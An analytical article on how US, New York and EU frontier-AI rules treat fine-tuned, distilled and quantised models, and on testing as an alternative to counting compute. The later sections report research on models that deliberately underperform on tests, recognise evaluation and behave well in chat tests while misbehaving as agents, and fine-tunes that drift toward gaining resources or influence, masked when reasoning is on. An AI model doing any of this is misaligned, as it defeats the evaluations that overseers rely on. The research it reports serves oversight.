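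The definition has no provision for distillation or synthetic data. If a student model is trained from random weights on a frontier model's outputs, presumably only the student's own training counts, however large the teacher is. Pruned and quantised versions of a frontier model keep weights from the original run, so they should still qualify as frontier models.

By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them and whether outsiders can check this. Recorded operations meet both criteria better than effective compute, which nobody can know before testing the model.

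### New York's distillation clause

New York's original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was the exception on distillation. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) defined two kinds of frontier model:

- a model trained with more than 1e26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million
- a model made by applying knowledge distillation to a model of the first kind, if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million

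The cost counted only the final training run, at average US cloud prices. At an assumed $2.50 an hour for an H100 chip and 40% utilisation, $5 million buys about 2.9e24 FLOP. The clause therefore covered distilled models trained with roughly a 35th of the compute needed for ordinary models to be covered. The 8-billion-parameter student in the earlier example would still have fallen outside the clause, because its training would cost only about $80,000 at these prices and its teacher was trained with less than 1e26 FLOP.

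The definition of distillation would have caused disputes. It covered any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". Students usually do not match much larger teachers in every capability, so a developer could have argued that its student's capabilities were not similar enough. The definition also excluded students the same size as their teachers. On-policy distillation, where the teacher rates the student's own answers, might not have counted as supervised learning.

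The original Act also applied its duties only to developers who had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models. A company that distilled models from a competitor's frontier model at $6 million each would have had no duties until it had made 17 of them, so the clause mainly affected companies that already trained very large models.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeals and replaces the original article. Its definition of a frontier model matches California's, including the wording on fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The amendment also removes the cost threshold and the distillation clause, according to Cooley's *New York’s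 Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The original Act also required large developers to describe how they would test whether someone could modify a frontier model, run it with more computing power or use it to create another frontier model in ways that increased the risk of serious harm. The new list of required contents has no equivalent, though developers must still protect unreleased weights from unauthorised modification.

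Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies are not frontier developers if they only use, host, license or build applications on other developers' models. The advice does not cover companies that retrain the weights. Whether those companies count as frontier developers depends on the same ambiguous wording as in California's law.

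### The federal bills

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the 1e26 threshold and counts compute from the original run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and any "other substantial modification" by the developer. California's text uses "material" instead of "substantial", but this may make little difference because both texts list fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shortens the list to "any subsequent substantial modification", so readers could think that minor fine-tuning does not count.

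Representatives Jay Obernolte, Lori Trahan and four others introduced the bill on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two further proposals as of 4 December, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

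The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The boundary between an updated model and a new one would then matter more than it does for transparency reports. Developers could wait months to release small corrections if every fine-tune needed new approval, but if none did, a developer could get approval for a weak version and train it much further afterwards.

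### Earlier American rules

Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, had a reporting threshold of 1e26 and a broader definition that also covered large general models that someone could easily modify to perform well at dangerous tasks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* compares this definition with other early ones.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, went furthest on fine-tuning. An earlier draft already defined the term, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. Under the final version, a fine-tuned copy of a covered model would have become a covered model itself if the fine-tuning took at least 3e25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Because the compute threshold was fixed, it equalled 30% of the original training compute for a model trained with 1e26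 FLOP, close to the EU's one third, but only 3% for a model trained with 1e27 FLOP.

The Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have controlled exports of the weights of closed models trained with 1e26 or more operations. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply.

| Rule | Treatment of later training | Distillation clause | Status in December 2026 |
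|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Outsider becomes a provider above a third of the original compute | No separate threshold | In use, not binding |
| California, SB 53 | Added to the original run | None | In force |
| New York, original RAISE Act | Not specified | Above $5 million | Replaced |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Added to the original run | None | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Added to the original run | None in the definition | Bill, since revised |
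| California, SB 1047 | Fine-tune covered from 3e25 operations and $10 million | None | Vetoed |

Other states have focused on oversight. Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, while Connecticut has adopted narrower rules on internal risk reporting and whistleblowers.

### Effective compute as a trigger for company tests

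Anthropic and OpenAI went further than these laws by using effective compute itself. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and also every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, called for new evaluations after every twofold increase in effective compute or major algorithmic breakthrough.

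Anthropic and OpenAI published very little about how they would measure effective compute. Anthropic described it as roughly the compute that would have been needed without improvements in pre-training or fine-tuning techniques, and suggested tracking it with a measure such as loss on a test set. Its policy did not specify the reference recipe, the test set or the fitted curve. OpenAI's framework did not define the term.

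These details matter because the triggers correspond to small differences. With the published constants and the best split, a fourfold increase lowers the base model's loss by about 0.05, and a twofold increase lowers it by about 0.026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a doubling adds roughly 3 points, which is about the same as the uncertainty when comparing two models. An outsider could not have told reliably whether OpenAI had reached its trigger. Reinforcement learning on reasoning hardly improves the prediction of ordinary text, so a measure based on loss would also miss most of its benefit.

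When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, it reported that the model was more capable than Claude 3 Opus but had not reached the fourfold threshold for a full round of tests. Anthropic tested the model anyway. It did not publish the estimated multiple, so nobody outside the company could check how close the model had come to the threshold.

In October 2024, Anthropic revised the policy so that the fourfold increase referred to performance on automated tests in risk-relevant areas, which is closer to measuring the dangerous abilities directly. The new version also required a full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had built up. Anthropic, one of the few companies to use effective compute in its safety rules, explained that it used calendar time because it did not yet have a more precise way to estimate the effect of these improvements.

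Later versions rely less on multiples. OpenAI's April 2025 framework dropped the twofold trigger and covers new frontier models, major changes in how a model is deployed, and updates and distilled models with an unexpectedly large increase in capability. Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, is built around risk reports every three to six months, with further analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those already covered. Under both, the company judges whether a modified model is different enough to need a new assessment.

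In California, a large frontier developer that does not follow its own published framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's framework used a fourfold increase in effective compute as the test for a "substantially modified" model, the state's attorney general could enforce that test, but would first need to know how the company measured effective compute.

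## Can testing a modified model replace counting its compute?

Testing is a better way than counting compute to find out how much a modification changed a model. But developers can't use it to determine in advance whether a rule will apply, and a test may show no change because it was too small or run under the wrong conditions.

The EU's one-third rule uses compute as a proxy for whether a modification has changed a model significantly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, examines how a regulator could assess the change itself. The regulator could test both models and compare their behaviour, or predict the difference from facts about the modification, such as its compute, data or price. Both approaches need a threshold for how much change makes a model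 new. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set one because they see it as a policy choice.

### Measuring the change directly

One option is to compare the capability profiles of the original and modified models. Tests with tasks of known difficulty give each model a level in each of four broad cognitive domains, and the distance between two models is the sum of the absolute differences between their levels. If a modification changes the levels from 4, 3, 5 and 2 to 5, 3, 4 and 2, the distance is 2.

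Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer this sum to the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up. If a second company then raised the first level from 5 to 6, the distance from the original would be 3. A regulator could therefore catch a chain of small modifications, a case the Commission's guidelines do not address. But the sum treats gains and losses alike, so a model ruined by coarse rounding would count as very different from its original.

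A profile can also stay the same while individual answers change. For this case, Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest a measure called CAPA (chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement), which comes from Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. It compares two models on multiple-choice questions:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

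Observed agreement is the chance that both models pick the same option, averaged over the questions. Expected agreement is what two unrelated models of the same accuracy would reach. With n options per question, it is

a1 × a2 + (1 − a1) × (1 − a2) / (n − 1)

where a1 and a2 are the average probabilities that the two models give to the correct option.

Suppose a model answers eight of ten four-option questions correctly. After fine-tuning, it gets one of those eight wrong, corrects one of its two earlier mistakes, and repeats the same wrong answer on the other. Its accuracy is still 80%, and the two versions give the same answer to eight questions. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.653, so CAPA is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42. A value of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

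When models express uncertainty, CAPA can be 0 even between a model and its exact copy, as if the two were unrelated. If a model always gives 70% to the correct option and 10% to each of the other three, its observed agreement with its copy is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1² = 0.52. The expected agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is 0. Real models are more confident in some answers than others, so their copies score above 0, but a regulator would still need to compare the original with itself before choosing a threshold.

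Pacchiardi and colleagues think capability profiles suit the AI Act better than answer-level comparisons, because the Act defines general-purpose models by the wide range of tasks they can perform, and comparing answers across that range would take a huge set of benchmarks. They acknowledge that a model's inclinations can change while its capabilities stay the same, and leave measuring such changes to future work.

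### Does compute predict the change?

Testing every modified model would be a lot of work, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also consider easier stand-ins, including compute. They mark compute as not applicable to quantisation, for which they would use the strength of the rounding instead. They add that removing abilities is much easier than adding them, so the same amount of compute can have very different effects.

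They therefore propose checking each stand-in before relying on it. For one type of modification, such as fine-tuning with LoRA, researchers would vary the compute, data and other settings across several models and measure how much the capability profiles change. The regulator would set a threshold for a setting only if it predicted that change well. None of the experiments below follows this procedure in full, but they give some idea of the results it would produce.

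In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) counted how many answers to about 25,000 benchmark questions flipped between right and wrong after various changes to Llama 3.1 8B. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Change | Answers that flipped | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Share of flips that were losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, same test run again | 1.3% | −0.02 | 49% |
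| 8-bit weights | 4.5% | 0.11 | 51% |
| 8-bit floating-point weights and activations | 8.7% | −0.04 | 50% |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | 1.73 | 57% |
| Half the weights removed, with distillation | 21.0% | 2.59 | 56% |

(The pruned version comes from the base model, the others from the instruction-tuned one.)

Rounding to 8 bits takes practically as many operations as rounding to 4, so compute could not have predicted that the 4-bit model would change nearly three times as many answers as the one with 8-bit weights. The third row shows that the result also depends heavily on the choice of measure. Almost 9% of the answers flipped, but gains and losses cancelled out, so an answer-level measure would show a change and a capability profile would barely move.

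Kübler and colleagues test whether a modification made a model worse by looking only at the flips, the questions that just one of the two versions answers correctly. If the modification did no harm, about half the flips should be losses, where only the original is correct. For the 4-bit model, 57% of about 3,200 flips were losses, far more than chance would produce. The test included enough questions to detect a drop in accuracy of 0.3 points.

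A smaller test can miss such a drop. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality*, had a language model grade answers to 220 prompts on a seven-point scale. A 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B was indistinguishable from the original to within 0.3 points. A 3-bit version lost 0.1 points on simple arithmetic problems, 0.5 on English prose and 1.1 on multi-step mathematics. The same 3-bit method did more than twice as much damage to a Llama model. The two studies used different models and measures, so their 4-bit results don't contradict each other.

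The amount of fine-tuning data is a weak guide to how much a model's abilities change. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared almost 30 models before and after further training, question by question, with a correction for lucky guesses. Instruction-tuned models trained on small sets of reasoning examples forgot little and gained little. With large sets, no single factor explained the results. Models trained on narrow coding data forgot a lot, and some trained on a broader mix forgot much less.

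Some of that forgetting reflected how the models formatted their answers. When the options contained numbers, some coding models answered with the number instead of the letter, and others put the answer inside Python code. Harmon and colleagues warn that the figures for these models depend heavily on how the tester extracts the answer.

A model's inclinations can change a lot even when the training run is tiny. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), the main series of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tunes all used the same 6,000 medical questions and the same amount of training, and differed only in the share of subtly harmful answers in the data. Kaplan asked the models whether they would take opportunities to gain resources or influence beyond what their task needed. The table shows how much the share of answers declining these opportunities changed,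 compared with a model trained only on correct medical advice.

| Harmful share of the training data | Reasoning switched off | Reasoning switched on |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −4.7 points | 0.0 |
| 50% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

Compute was the same in every row, so it could not have predicted any of the differences. At an assumed 300 tokens per example, each run took about 1.3e17 FLOP, which is about 1/250,000 of the lowest cut-off in the Commission's guidelines.

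### What a test can miss

The right-hand column of that table shows how testers can miss a modification. With reasoning on, which is how many people would test such a model, the version trained on 75% harmful data looked the same as the harmless one, because a few hundred tokens of reasoning hid most of the drift. Its weights had still changed, and anyone who switched reasoning off to save money would get the altered behaviour.

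An average score can also hide drift. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, Kaplan found no change in the overall score, although two of the seven had clearly shifted. (He wrote new questions for those two before the main experiment.) A capability profile would probably have missed both shifts, because it measures what a model can do, not what it is inclined to do.

Halving the smallest change a test can detect takes four times as many questions. Kaplan's test of 30 questions on self-interest, each in six wordings, could detect a shift of about 3 points with reasoning on. With reasoning off, the answers varied more, and the test could detect only shifts of 6.5 points or more. For his 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable shift ranged from 11 to 23 points. The unmodified model used for comparison can also give different results each time it is tested. In Kaplan's earlier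 study, two runs of the same model had the same outcome on only 31 of 40 hard problems.

A low score is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Heim and Koessler note that small changes in a prompt can change results greatly, and that developers can choose favourable tests or make a model underperform on purpose. A regulator can reduce the risk of underestimating a model by fine-tuning it before testing, but that requires access to the weights or the developer's help.

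The hardest problem is that a model may recognise that it is being tested. Kaplan found at least as much drift on the questions that looked most like tests as on the others, so recognition probably did not shape his results, though he could not rule it out. He also describes an outside evaluator who declined to give an alignment assessment because the model seemed to detect that it was being evaluated. He cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which additional safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat-style tests, while it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Comparing a model before and after modification cancels many of a test's flaws, but it does not cancel this one if the modification changed how the model responds to being tested.

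### High scores as a sign of undeclared compute

Tests could also help check the compute figure a developer reports. A regulator would plot benchmark scores against training compute for models whose figures it trusts, then investigate any model that scores far above the curve at its reported compute.

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the benchmark-based scale described earlier, a model trained with ten times its declared compute should be roughly 9 to 11 points above the curve, which is large enough to notice. But an honest developer can get the same result through reasoning training, since Epoch AI's central estimate of its benefit was also about tenfold. Distillation on general text, equivalent to about twice the compute, would add only about 3 points, but a student trained on a strong teacher's reasoning could stand out much more on mathematics. Training on the test questions themselves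 would also raise the score.

The pattern of scores may help tell these cases apart. Undeclared pre-training should raise a model's scores in most subjects, while targeted training should raise them mainly in the subjects it targeted. The pattern would not distinguish undeclared pre-training from distillation on general text, which also has broad effects. A developer who wanted to hide compute could also make the model do badly on the tests.

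A high score is therefore a reason to ask for records, but it doesn't prove that the declaration was false. Erben and colleagues suggest other ways to verify declared compute, including checking whether the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates agree, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters.

### Can a test identify a model's ancestor?

If a developer hides that a model started from someone else's weights, the count will omit the compute used to train those weights. A fingerprint is one way to detect this. Before release, the original developer trains its own model to give an unusual response to certain secret prompts. If another company's model gives the same response, it probably descends from the original.

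*Construction-Driven Injection* (2026) measured how well such fingerprints survive modification. These are the results for the best method on Qwen3.5-9B:

| Modification | Fingerprint success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 99.6% |
| Fine-tuning on general instructions | 87.8% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 93.8% |
| 4-bit quantisation | 94.7% |
| Pruning, 30% | 68.1% |
| Pruning, 40% | 17.0% |

The miss rate is thus about 5% after 4-bit quantisation but 83% after heavy pruning. Using more prompts would lower it. If each prompt worked independently 17% of the time, at least one of 20 would work in about 98% of cases. An investigator also needs the false-positive rate, the share of unrelated models that would give the secret response by chance. It should be very low if the response is strange enough, but only tests on many unrelated models can confirm that.

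A fingerprint has to be in place before the model is copied. The study tested fine-tuning, quantisation and pruning, but not distillation, in which the student doesn't have to inherit any of the teacher's weights.

Without a fingerprint, an investigator could look for shared mistakes. But Goel and colleagues found that models from different developers make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. A high score on CAPA, their measure of this similarity, is therefore poor evidence that one strong model descends from another. If both sets of weights are public, comparing them directly should work better, because networks trained separately from random starting values would not be expected to match weight by weight.

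Tests of a model's internal workings can answer the related question of whether someone has altered its safety training. In *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), the test classified 71% of models correctly when the threshold came from the other models in the sample. The sample had only 14 models, so the true rate could plausibly be from 45% to 88%. The test also doesn't identify which model the tested one was derived from.

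### Compute, capabilities or the developer?

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use a compute threshold to pick out the models that deserve attention, and then use tests to decide what precautions each one needs. They compare this to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of first checking the concentration of a contaminant and carrying out a full risk assessment only if the concentration exceeds a set level.

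Heim and Koessler's main reason is timing. Developers plan large training runs, so they know the approximate compute before they start and can protect the weights from theft during training. Tests can begin only once there is a model to test. Compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can confirm how much a customer used without seeing the data or the model's design. Heim and Koessler advise against using effective compute as a legal threshold for now, because there is no standard way to measure it and outsiders would struggle to check it.

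Some of these advantages are weaker for modified models. Heim and Koessler argue that a developer can't easily cut compute without making the model less capable, but distilling from an existing teacher allows this to some extent. A cloud provider can confirm how many operations a fine-tune used, but not how many another company used years earlier to train the original. Someone planning a fine-tune can still calculate its direct compute in advance.

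Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that compute is a poor stand-in for risk and that thresholds could soon be obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she overlooks the thresholds' limited role as a first filter. But they accept much of her premise, because they think compute is only loosely related to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk. A year later, Erben and colleagues wrote that the link between pre-training compute and capability had weakened further. They would use thresholds only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, rather than to track a fixed level of capability.

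In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large AI developers instead of using individual models to trigger regulation. These developers could be identified, for example, by their annual spending on research and development or on compute. They expect this to cover five to ten companies in the United States. They object that a fixed compute threshold covers more and more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper, and that a regulator would find it hard to keep the threshold up to date. An AI system may also combine several models with other software, so no single model's compute describes it.

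For those companies, most disputes over how to count compute would no longer affect whether the law applies. For example, the developer would be covered whether or not a teacher's training counts toward its student's total. Spending on failed experiments would count too. The rules could also deal with risks that aren't tied to a particular model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by employees.

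Spending thresholds work least well for outsiders who modify someone else's model. At the prices used earlier, $5 million buys about 2.9e24 FLOP, more than a third of the compute used to train an 8e24 FLOP model. A company could spend that much on modifying an open model and stay far below any spending threshold meant for the largest developers. Lowering the threshold enough to include that company would also bring in many companies that pose little risk. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't rule out model-based rules alongside their own, and a limit on the compute used for a modification could cover some of these outsiders, though it would still miss fine-tunes as small as Kaplan's.
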